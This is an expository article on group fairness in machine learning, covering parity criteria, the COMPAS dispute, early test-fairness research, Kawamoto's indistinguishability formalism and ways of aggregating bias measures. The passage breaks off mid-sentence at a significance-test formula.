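# Group fairness as indistinguishability: how parity criteria follow from the property groups are required to share

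## Groups, predictions and the quantities that can be compared

Group fairness is the idea that a procedure for making decisions about people should treat groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, alike in some stated respect. It matters most where an institution uses predictions to make many similar decisions, as when a bank predicts which borrowers will repay, a college which applicants will graduate, or a court which defendants will be arrested again. Since the 1960s, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have turned the idea into dozens of exact definitions. Most of these are parity criteria, each of which requires some numerical property of a group, called the base property, to be equal or nearly equal in every group. For example, the base property might be a group's loan approval rate. If women and men have the same approval rate, the two groups are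 indistinguishable to anyone who looks only at approval rates.

The difficulty lies in choosing the property, because groups that match in one can differ widely in another.

### Features, scores, decisions and outcomes

*Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes the usual set-up using a few variables. A person has features X, such as income and credit history. A decision system computes a score R from these features and usually compares it with a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). The actual outcome Y becomes known later. In lending, for example, Y = 1 if the borrower repays and Y = 0 if not. The protected attribute A is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. A can also combine several characteristics, so that Black women and Black men, for example, count as separate groups.

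Leaving A out of the features rarely hides it, because many features carry a little information about group membership and together they can carry a lot. Visits to Pinterest are weak evidence that an American user is a woman, but a whole browsing history allows a much better guess. This is one reason to test a system by its results for each group and not just by its inputs.

The set-up also makes the simplifying assumption that the decision has no effect on the outcome, which is false when a college offers tutoring to a student it predicts will drop out. And it treats every outcome as knowable, although a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

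Within these limits, a few rates describe how a system treats a group. In the lending case, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the bank grants the loan. The bar ∣ means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) is the probability that someone in group a gets a loan.

| Quantity | In words | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who would repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) |
| Selection rate | Share of the group who get a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) |
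| True positive rate | Among those who would repay, the share who get a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) |
| False positive rate | Among those who would not repay, the share who get a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) |
| Precision | Among those who get a loan, the share who repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) |

The false negative rate, the share of good borrowers the bank refuses, is one minus the true positive rate. Precision is also called positive predictive value.

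The base rate is a property of the group, so the bank cannot change it by moving a threshold. The other four rates also depend on the bank's rule. To find a true or false positive rate, an auditor sorts people by what they went on to do and then checks how the system had decided about them, whereas for precision the auditor sorts by the decision first and then checks what people did. The formulas for the true positive rate and precision swap the events on either side of the conditioning bar, and their values can differ widely.

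Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give an example of how comparing a single rate can miss a large difference between groups. Each of two groups has four members, two qualified and two not. The system classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. The base rate and the selection rate are one half in both groups, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would find no disparity. Yet the true positive rate and precision are both 100% in one group and zero in the other.

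"Positive" means only that the event is coded as 1, and the event may be a bad one. In lending and hiring, a false positive is an undeserved benefit, but in criminal justice, where the predicted event is usually a new offence, it means a person is wrongly marked as dangerous.

### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions came to wide attention through COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 article by the news organisation ProPublica, described how courts across the United States used scores of this kind to inform decisions about who goes free, starting with bond amounts.

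ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method behind the article. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the software labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted medium and high together as "higher risk", because the developer's own guide notes that supervision agencies take more interest in both. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, which is of course not quite the same thing as a new crime. For the error rates they used 7,214 people, and their counts for the two largest groups give these figures:

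| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated low risk (selection rate) | 41.2% | 65.2% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

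ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, rejected the charge. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters had used statistics that took no account of the groups' different base rates. Its own test was whether Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at the same rate. By that test COMPAS did reasonably well, even on ProPublica's figures, with precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended at somewhat higher rates in every risk category, so a given label, if anything, slightly understated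 their measured risk.

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same records but chose different properties to equalize. ProPublica wanted equal error rates among people who had behaved the same way, while Northpointe wanted equal reoffending rates among people with the same COMPAS rating. The groups hardly differed on a third property, a measure of accuracy defined as how often, in a randomly chosen pair of defendants, the one who reoffends sooner has the higher score. ProPublica put this at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

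Northpointe is statistically correct that when one group reoffends more often, even the best possible predictor will generally produce different error rates. This explains the gap but doesn't show that it is acceptable. A defendant who would not have reoffended may care little that the label was accurate on average for others who shared it. Mathematicians soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both ProPublica's demand and Northpointe's own test when base rates differ, so the company could not have met the first without failing the second.

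The data had a flaw that affects the two positions unequally. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in the cutoff for screening dates that left too many reoffenders in the set. The overall reoffending rate was 45.1% in ProPublica's version and 36.2% after correction, so the base rates and precision in the table are too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders. ProPublica's main contrast, between false positive rates of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, therefore remains after the correction. The relative gap does depend on the threshold for "higher risk", and it widened when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high rating.

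### The earlier dispute over tests

American psychologists had already studied much of this. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests used in hiring and admissions were discriminatory. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the research that followed, most of it done between 1966 and 1976.

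T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, defined test bias in terms of errors of prediction. If a college fits one line to the data of all its students to predict grades from test scores, the test is biased by her definition when the line's predictions for some group are consistently too high or too low. Northpointe's later position is close to Cleary's, since both require a score to mean the same thing whoever has it.

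Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness should be judged by how an institution uses a test, and that a common prediction line was not enough. He wanted the number of people selected divided by the number who would succeed to be equal across groups. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the same ratio. COMPAS fails this check too on the published counts. It put 1.14 Black defendants in the higher-risk class for every Black defendant who reoffended, compared with 0.88 white defendants for every white defendant who reoffended.

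In the same year Richard Darlington rewrote the rival definitions as correlations between group membership, test score and outcome, so that they could be compared directly. One of the four versions required no correlation between group and score. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. He backed none of the four, and proposed instead that an institution state openly how many points of later performance it would give up to admit a member of a disadvantaged group, and then select accordingly.

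In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if selected should have the same probability of selection in every group, which means equal true positive rates. Cole also compared how the competing definitions would treat the same set of applicants. In one case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance equally well in both groups, but about 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority would succeed. Selection by predicted performance, which satisfies Cleary's definition, admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% and 21.6%. Cole's own rule admits 16.4% and 20.9%, and gives everyone who would succeed a 32% chance of a place. Darlington's proposal, with a half-point bonus for minority applicants, admits 20% of each group.

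The test in this example meets Cleary's standard, yet changing the definition of fairness more than triples the number of minority students admitted. Under Cole's rule, somewhat more of the people the institution admitted would fail. In the two cases with the largest declines, the expected success rate of those selected fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had defined the criteria that each side of the COMPAS dispute would later rely on. One pair of conditions requires an institution to select, from each group, the same share of those who would succeed and reject the same share of those who would fail (equal true positive and true negative rates). The other pair requires selections to be correct equally often across groups, and rejections likewise. Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because they thought group parity could not work in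 practice and could even legitimize the discrimination it was meant to correct. They preferred that institutions explicitly weigh the social value of reducing disadvantage when selecting people.

Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness then nearly stopped. Looking back in 2001, Cole found that it had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair. Thorndike had given part of the reason in 1974 when he wrote that "one's value system is deeply involved" in any judgment of fair use. In the newer field, Procaccia and de Raaij observe that a decade of work has yielded dozens of fairness axioms but no consensus on the right one. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the sixty-year-old debate as unresolved.

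More accurate counting would not have ended either dispute, because Cleary disagreed with Cole, and Northpointe with ProPublica, about what to count. In what respect should groups be alike? Does the answer come from the institution, a theory of justice, how the data were produced, or the people affected by the decisions?

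## How a fairness criterion is derived from a base property

Most of the fairness criteria in these disputes are derived in the same way. The first step is to choose a quantity that varies from person to person, such as a bank's decision on a loan. The second is to choose whom to compare within each group, which might be all the applicants or only those who would repay. These two choices fix the base property. For example, loan decisions among all applicants give the selection rate, and decisions among those who would repay give the true positive rate. The fairness criterion then requires the quantity to have the same distribution among the chosen people in every group.

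Many fairness criteria differ only in name. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reduces most of the criteria in use to independence, separation and sufficiency.

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. (A now refers to a group, not the protected attribute.) In A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in B, 30 would. The bank approves 48 of the 60 repayers in A and 8 of the other 40 applicants. In B, it approves 24 of the 30 repayers and 14 of the other 70 applicants. The selection rates for all applicants are 56% in A and 38% in B, but the gap disappears if only repayers are counted, because the bank approves 80% of them in each group.

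The quantity needs a unit as well as a name. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, a framework for comparing fairness measures, work through Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which had a budget of 3.89 billion Australian dollars for the last quarter of 2024. An equal split among families would give each about 1,275 dollars a month, while an equal split among children would give 896 dollars per child. A family with two children would therefore get 1,275 dollars under the first split and 1,792 under the second. Small and large families cannot match both per family and per child. (The actual scheme does neither, since the subsidy falls as income rises.)

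The choice of whom to compare can matter even more. Suppose women earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours. Equal average pay would then mean higher hourly pay for women, so anyone who objects to unequal hourly pay should compare only women and men with similar hours. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls parity within such comparable groups conditional demographic parity. It also gives the example of Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men because they more often applied to programmes that accepted few people, but were not at a disadvantage within programmes.

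Adding a condition can widen a gap. In the same chapter, a model trained on synthetic hiring data selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. Among applicants with the top test score, the gap between men and non-binary applicants grows from 12 percentage points to 33. Test scores therefore don't explain the disparity, though the estimate is rough because only 22 non-binary applicants had the top score. A badly chosen condition can also hide discrimination. If an employer requires an unnecessary degree knowing that fewer women hold one, a comparison of equally educated women and men may well show no gap.

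### Kawamoto's formal version

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, writes the recipe in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what an observer knows or can tell apart. The central notion is conditional indistinguishability. It holds when two parts of a dataset, each picked out by its own condition, have nearly the same distribution of some variable. In symbols, the requirement is

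D(μ₀ ‖ μ₁) ≤ ε

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two distributions. The table gives the full set of symbols, with the comparison of repayers as an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| w | The dataset used for the test | The 200 applications |
| ψ₀, ψ₁ | The conditions that pick out the people to compare | "In A and would repay"; "in B and would repay" |
| w∣ψ₀, w∣ψ₁ | The sub-datasets that meet these conditions | 60 applications from A; 30 from B |
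| x | The variable compared | The bank's decision |
| μ₀, μ₁ | The distribution of x in each sub-dataset | 80% approved and 20% refused, in both |
| D | A measure of how far apart two distributions are | Total variation distance |
| ε | The tolerance | 0, for exact parity |

To check the requirement on a finite dataset, an auditor extracts the two sub-datasets, calculates the distance between their distributions of x, and compares that distance with ε. If nobody in one group meets the condition, that group has no sub-dataset, so the distance can't be calculated.

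For D, Kawamoto uses total variation distance when defining fairness:

D(μ₀ ‖ μ₁) = the maximum, over all events R, of |μ₀(R) − μ₁(R)|

An event is any set of possible values of x. With a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the difference between the two approval rates. With more than two possible results, the distance can be above zero even when the approval rates match. Suppose the bank can also send an application to manual review. It approves half of each group, sends 20% of A and 40% of B to review, and refuses the remaining 30% of A and 10% of B. The distance is then 0.2, because the chance of refusal differs by 20 points.

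Other distances can be used, and they can give different results. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) adapts independence, separation and sufficiency to numerical predictions and compares the groups by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities, and its value depends on which group comes first. If a bank approves 80% of the repayers in one group and all of those in another, the total variation distance is 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first group to the second is infinite, because refusals occur in the first and never in the second, while the divergence in the opposite direction is about 0.22. The choice of D can therefore determine whether any finite tolerance would accept such a difference.

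An earlier version, *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019), expressed indistinguishability through counterfactual knowledge, meaning what an observer would know if the data had looked noticeably different. The 2020 version corrects errors in that account and drops the counterfactual part as complicated and unintuitive. Fairness can also be defined in logic without statistics. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) defines demographic parity for software agents that plan sequences of actions, in terms of whether an agent knows its plan will achieve a result, such as a loan, for men and women alike. That account does not yet include probabilities, so it has no obvious place for a tolerance.

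Kawamoto acknowledges that most of the properties were already known and that the new part is writing them in one logical language. This makes each choice in a criterion explicit and separate from the others. The logic does not determine which choices to make, though, and a criterion that holds in the test data may fail among next year's applicants.

### The standard criteria, one by one

**Independence** uses the simplest conditions, "in A" and "in B", and compares decisions. For a yes-or-no decision it requires

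|P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ group B)| ≤ ε

Kawamoto calls this "group fairness up to bias ε" and uses the name "independence" only when ε = 0. The bank's rule has a distance of 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18, so it fails independence but satisfies group fairness up to bias ε for any ε of at least 0.18.

**Separation** adds the actual outcome to both conditions. The decision must have nearly the same distribution in each group among people with outcome y, for every possible y:

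|P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, group B)| ≤ ε, for y = 0 and y = 1

The two comparisons cover true positive rates and false positive rates. Kawamoto motivates separation with a bank that wants to lend less often to people with a higher default rate. Independence forbids this when default rates differ between groups, but separation allows approval rates to differ as far as actual outcomes account for the difference. The bank in the example satisfies separation exactly. It approves 80% of repayers in each group (48 of 60 in A and 24 of 30 in B) and 20% of non-repayers in each group (8 of 40 in A and 14 of 70 in B).

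**Equal opportunity** keeps only separation's comparison among people with the advantageous outcome. In lending, this means equal true positive rates, so borrowers who would repay are approved at the same rate in each group. Cole had proposed the same criterion for college admissions. Kawamoto compares each group with everyone outside it and requires exact equality. A bank could satisfy equal opportunity while approving 5% of the non-repayers in one group and 50% in the other, which separation would rule out.

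**Sufficiency** swaps the roles of decision and outcome. The condition now names what the bank decided, and the variable compared is what the applicant would do:

|P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = d, group A) − P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = d, group B)| ≤ ε, for d = 0 and d = 1

This again involves two comparisons. Approved applicants must be equally likely to repay regardless of group (equal precision), and the same must hold for refused applicants. The bank in the example fails both. In group A, 86% of approved applicants would repay, compared with 63% in group B. Among refused applicants, 27% of those in A and 10% of those in B would have repaid.

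Kawamoto applies the same criteria to a detector that warns a self-driving car of people crossing the road. Under separation, men and women who are actually crossing are equally likely to be detected, which matters a great deal to pedestrians. Sufficiency matters more to the driver because it makes a warning equally reliable whether the detector reports a man or a woman.

The derivations work for scores as well as decisions, but parity in one does not always imply parity in the other. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, then so do decisions made with a common threshold. But scores can satisfy sufficiency when the decisions based on them do not. Suppose every approved applicant has a score of either 0.9 or 0.6, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. If most approved applicants in A have 0.9 and most in B have 0.6, precision will be higher in A.

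Some base properties fit the general idea of parity but not Kawamoto's formula. Thorndike's 1971 rule uses the ratio of the number selected to the number who would succeed. In the lending example, this ratio is 56/60, or 0.93, in group A and 38/30, or 1.27, in group B. Because the ratio can exceed one, it is not a probability within a sub-dataset, so Thorndike's criterion must compare the two groups' ratios directly instead of comparing two distributions.

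### Three lending rules

The lending example shows how much the fairness criterion depends on the base property. Rule 1 is the bank's original policy. Rules 2 and 3 keep all of its decisions in A and change only those in B. In B, rule 2 approves all 30 repayers and 26 other applicants, while rule 3 approves 18 repayers and 3 others.

| | Group A, all rules | Group B, rule 1 | Group B, rule 2 | Group B, rule 3 |
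|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Approved, would not repay | 8 | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| Refused, would repay | 12 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Refused, would not repay | 32 | 56 | 44 | 67 |
| Selection rate | 0.56 | 0.38 | **0.56** | 0.21 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | **0.80** | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.54 | **0.86** |
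| Share of refused who would not repay | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Bold marks the places where B matches A. Rule 1 equalizes the error rates, rule 2 equalizes only the selection rate, and rule 3 equalizes only precision. Rule 2 approves 18 more people in B than rule 1 does, but only 6 of the 18 would repay. Under rule 3, approved applicants in B repay at the same rate as those in A, but only 21 people in B are approved.

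Even then, rule 3 meets only half of sufficiency, because 27% of refused applicants in A would have repaid, compared with 15% in B. To match A on both halves, the bank would have to approve only about 5 of B's 100 applicants.

Total variation distance puts the criteria on one scale. The next table gives the smallest tolerance at which each rule would pass each criterion.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
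|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.18 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Rules 2 and 3 are equally far from equal opportunity, but B's repayers do better than A's under rule 2 and worse under rule 3. The distance measures only the size of the gap, so an auditor also needs the rates to tell which group's repayers do worse.

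Trained models show milder forms of the same pattern. In the synthetic hiring data in *Group Fairness Metrics*, the model wrongly rejects 19% of suitable men, 26% of suitable women and 36% of suitable non-binary applicants. But its precision is between 77% and 82% for all three groups, and about 95% of its rejections in each group are correct, so an auditor who checked only sufficiency would find little difference between the groups.

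### What an observer can tell

"Indistinguishable" is meant literally here, as a guessing game shows. A referee tosses a coin to choose group A or B, draws a random applicant from that group, and shows only the bank's decision to a guesser, who must guess the group. Under rule 1, the best strategy is to guess A after an approval and B after a refusal. This is right for the 56 approved applicants in A and the 62 refused applicants in B, or 118 of the 200, so the guesser succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

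The guesser's best possible success rate is one half plus half the total variation distance. Under rule 1 the distance is 0.18, so the rate is 59%. Under rule 2 the decision doesn't help the guesser, and the rate is 50%. Under rule 3 the rate is 67.5%.

To test separation, the referee must play the game twice, once drawing only from repayers and once only from non-repayers. Under rule 1, the guesser does no better than chance in either round. Under rule 2, the guesser can guess the group correctly 60% of the time among repayers, and a refusal identifies the group with certainty because rule 2 refuses no repayers in B.

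This analysis concerns a single decision. If the referee showed the guesser 100 decisions drawn at random from one group, with selection rates of 56% and 38% for the two groups, the guesser would identify the group correctly more than nine times out of ten. A difference that is hard to notice in one case can therefore be obvious to anyone with access to the records. Rule 2 also makes the groups indistinguishable only by their loan decisions, so the rest of the application could still reveal the group.

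### The contrast with individual fairness

Individual fairness starts from people instead of groups. The intuition, as *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) puts it, is that people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar predictions or decisions. The standard formal version is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people's features, and f(x) is the decision or the probability of a favourable decision. The function d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and L limits how fast treatment may change as that difference grows.

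*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) points out two difficulties with this formula. First, someone has to supply d, so much of deciding what is fair becomes deciding who is similar. Second, if applicants vary continuously, say by income, any cut-off for a yes-or-no decision will separate two people who are almost identical. Taken strictly, the condition would then allow only rules that treat everyone the same.

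Ben-David and colleagues are mainly concerned with what distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness. They argue that both depend on comparison. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, this may show only that the university made a mistake. The applicant has a stronger complaint of unfairness if they can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Mendez and Kampik use the word "fairness" more broadly. They count "equity" among their fairness measures and define it as each person getting at least what that person needs, whatever others receive. Giving someone less than they need would be wrong by the standard of Ben-David and colleagues, but not, strictly speaking, unfair.

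The difference is in the evidence needed to show a violation. Under this definition, a violation of individual fairness can always be shown with a set of cases no larger than some fixed number, and it remains a violation whatever other cases exist. For the similarity condition, that number is two. If the bank approved one applicant and refused another with a nearly identical file, its decisions about other applicants would not remove the inconsistency.

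A violation of group parity, by contrast, can disappear when more cases are added. Rule 1 violates independence, with selection rates of 56% in A and 38% in B. Now suppose 50 more people from B had applied and the bank had approved 46 of them. The selection rate in B would be 84 out of 150, or 56%, which would remove the violation without changing any of the original 200 decisions. So even the complete set of 200 files would not prove unfairness once more cases came in. The evidence for a group disparity is a pattern across the whole population, which is why a refused applicant may find it hard to use. The applicant can show that the bank made an error, but that error alone isn't evidence of a difference in rates.

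Individual and group fairness can each hold without the other. A bank might treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still approve the two groups at very different rates because the groups differ in income. Conversely, rule 1 satisfies separation but approves 48 of the repayers in A and refuses 12. If applicants are similar when they are willing and able to repay, those 12 can fairly complain that similar applicants were approved, even though error rates are equal across the groups. The two kinds of fairness may also conflict in practice. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that strict group parity often requires treating similar individuals differently according to their group.

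Making the groups smaller doesn't turn group fairness into individual fairness. A criterion for Black women over sixty with low incomes still compares rates, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* classes even very fine-grained criteria like this as group measures. A more promising link starts from individuals. Ben-David and colleagues propose scoring how likely each person is to have evidence of mistreatment, then averaging the scores within each group. An auditor can compare this average between groups as a base property, and unlike an error rate, it can be traced to specific people and their complaints.

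### The contrast with indistinguishability from reality

A second line of research uses the same vocabulary for a different comparison. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what could make a 70% prediction of five-year survival correct for a single patient, who either survives or doesn't, and only once. They treat the predictor as a simulator that generates an outcome for each patient by tossing a coin weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor is good if nobody can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

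"Nobody" means a specified class of distinguishers, which are algorithms that examine a case and output 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every distinguisher T in the class,

|P(T = 1 on real cases) − P(T = 1 on simulated cases)| ≤ ε

This formula compares the real distribution with the model's, whereas the parity formula compares the distributions of two groups of people. The formulas are otherwise similar, and if the class contained every possible distinguisher, the largest difference would again be a total variation distance.

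The difficulty of the test depends on what the distinguishers may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing survival predictions. At the first level, the board gets patient files with real or simulated outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can query the prediction program about other patients, and at the fourth, it can read the code. Under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, passing the last two levels can require far more complex predictors than passing the first two. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-assessment programs instead of giving them only past predictions.

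Groups enter at the second level, which they prove is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every subgroup on a chosen list as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why one might want this. A model of disease risk can be well calibrated for patients in general but badly wrong for a small number with a certain medical history, and it would be unwise to rely on it for those patients.

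Two simple predictors for the lending example show how far this is from parity. The first gives everyone in A a 0.6 chance of repaying and everyone in B a 0.3 chance. These predictions match each group's actual repayment rate, so distinguishers given only group, prediction and outcome cannot tell real repayments from simulated ones. Yet an applicant's group can be determined with certainty from the score, and a bank that lent to everyone scoring above 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B.

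The second predictor gives all 200 applicants 0.45, the overall repayment rate. It is calibrated for the population as a whole, and the groups are perfectly indistinguishable by score, so it satisfies independence and separation. But it understates repayment in A and overstates it in B, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever the applicant is in A and repays does so for 30% of real cases and 22.5% of simulated ones.

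The first predictor would also fail on a longer list of subgroups if, for example, applicants in A with steady jobs repaid more often than the rest of A. But improving the predictions would not remove the gap between the groups, because a perfect predictor passes every test of this kind and still predicts that 60% of A and 30% of B will repay.

The two ideas overlap at one point, because a score calibrated within each group always satisfies sufficiency. The first predictor satisfies it only trivially, since no score occurs in both groups. Recent theory still uses the comparison with reality. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) studies how well distinguishers can tell genuine data points from modelled ones by comparing the losses from acting on predictions. It proves that passing these tests is equivalent in power to being calibrated overall and accurate on average across the chosen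 subgroups. A lender that met this standard would still have to decide whether approval rates of 60% and 30% are acceptable.

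## How much difference is allowed, and between which groups

To build a fairness measure with approval rates as the base property, a lender must also decide which groups to compare, whether to subtract or divide their rates, and how to combine the results if there are more than two groups. It also needs a tolerance, since real groups almost never have exactly equal rates. Any of these decisions can change whether the same set of loans passes.

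### Four choices behind one number

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, break measures of bias down into four building blocks. One is the base property, which they call the base measure. The others are the pairs of groups to compare, the comparison within each pair, and a "reduction" that turns all the comparisons into a single number. In symbols,

bias = ⊙ over the chosen pairs (i, j) of [ F(i) ⊘ F(j) ]

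where F(i) is the base property of group i. The sign ⊘ stands for the comparison, such as a difference or a ratio, and ⊙ for the reduction, such as the maximum.

Three published measures start from the selection rate but differ in the other blocks. The last column of the table shows the result of applying them to rule 1 of the lending example, under which the bank approves 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 38 of 100 in group B.

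| Measure | Pairs compared | Comparison | Reduction | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calders–Verwer disparity | A group and everyone outside it | Difference | Maximum | 0.18 |
| Statistical parity subgroup fairness | Each subgroup and the whole population | Absolute difference | Mean weighted by group size | 0.09 |
| Differential bias | Every pair of subgroups | One minus the ratio | Maximum | 0.32 |

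The second value is half the first because each group is now compared with all 200 applicants, 47% of whom get a loan, and each group makes up half of that total. The choice of pairs affects ratios too. B's approval rate is 68% of A's but 81% of the overall rate, so an auditor who required at least 80% would fail the bank if they compared B with A but pass it if they compared B with all applicants.

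Differential bias measures how far a system departs from differential fairness, a criterion for intersecting groups such as Black women. It requires, for every pair of subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ i) / P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ j) ≤ e^ε

The two bounds are reciprocals, so it makes no difference which group comes first. With ε = 0 the rates must be equal, and the maximum allowed differential bias is 1 − e^(−ε). Rule 1 has a ratio of 0.56/0.38, or about 1.47. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.39, so the rule satisfies differential fairness for any ε of at least 0.39. This ε is on a different scale from the one in Kawamoto's definition, where the same rule needed a tolerance of 0.18. If a bank approved nobody in one subgroup and somebody in another, no finite ε would be enough.

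Differences and ratios diverge most when rates are low. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 60% and 59%, but the ratio is 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The ratio seems closer to what applicants care about when a benefit is scarce, because people in one group have half the chance of people in the other. But the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. In the first case the refusal rates are 98% and 99%, so their ratio is 0.99, while the difference is still one percentage point.

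Even a familiar measure can hide a choice of this kind. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos define the ratio of selection rates symmetrically, as the smaller of the two possible fractions. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) always puts the marginalised group's rate in the numerator of the "80% rule". A bank that approved 38% of a privileged group and 56% of a marginalised one would fail the symmetric version with a ratio of 0.68 and pass the other with 1.47.

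With more than two groups, it matters how their differences are reduced to a single number. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, observe that many fairness metrics calculate one quantity per group and then report the largest difference between any two groups. This ignores the groups in between. Suppose one bank approves 60%, 60%, 40% and 40% of four groups, and another approves 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%. The largest difference is 20 points at both. Sheng and colleagues suggest measures that use all the groups, among them the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0.10 for the first bank and 0.075 for the second. If a bank halves every group's approval rate, the largest difference also halves but the Gini index stays the same, so the index may mislead an auditor who thinks in percentage points.

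Weighting by group size can make a small gap in a large group count for more than a large gap in a small group, even though members of the small group have far more reason to complain. For example, a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants and has an approval rate 30 percentage points below average contributes 0.006 to a weighted mean, while a subgroup with half the applicants and a gap of 2 percentage points contributes 0.01.

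Krasanakis and Papadopoulos built their blocks into FairBench, a Python library that calculates many combinations of them at once. In a sample report, the lowest group selection rate is 4.9%. The largest difference in selection rate between two groups is 0.209 and the smallest ratio is 0.19, so one group's rate is less than a fifth of another's. When the library compares each group with the whole population instead, the largest difference falls to 0.139 and the smallest ratio rises to 0.26. The true positive rates in the same report are fairly close, with a smallest ratio of 0.93.

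### Tolerance and chance

FairBench can build a tolerance into a comparison by replacing each gap with

max(0, gap − ε)

so that gaps up to ε count as zero. The auditor can apply this to each comparison or only to the final number. Suppose four groups of equal size have approval rates 9 points below average, and 3, 3 and 3 points above it, and the tolerance is 5 points. If the auditor averages the gaps first, the result is 4.5 points, which is within the tolerance. If the auditor applies the tolerance to each group first, the 9-point gap still shows up. Averaging first lets the groups that do well make up for the one that does badly.

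A significance test does a different job from a tolerance. It shows whether a gap would be surprising if the groups had the same underlying rate and only chance separated them. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual statistic is

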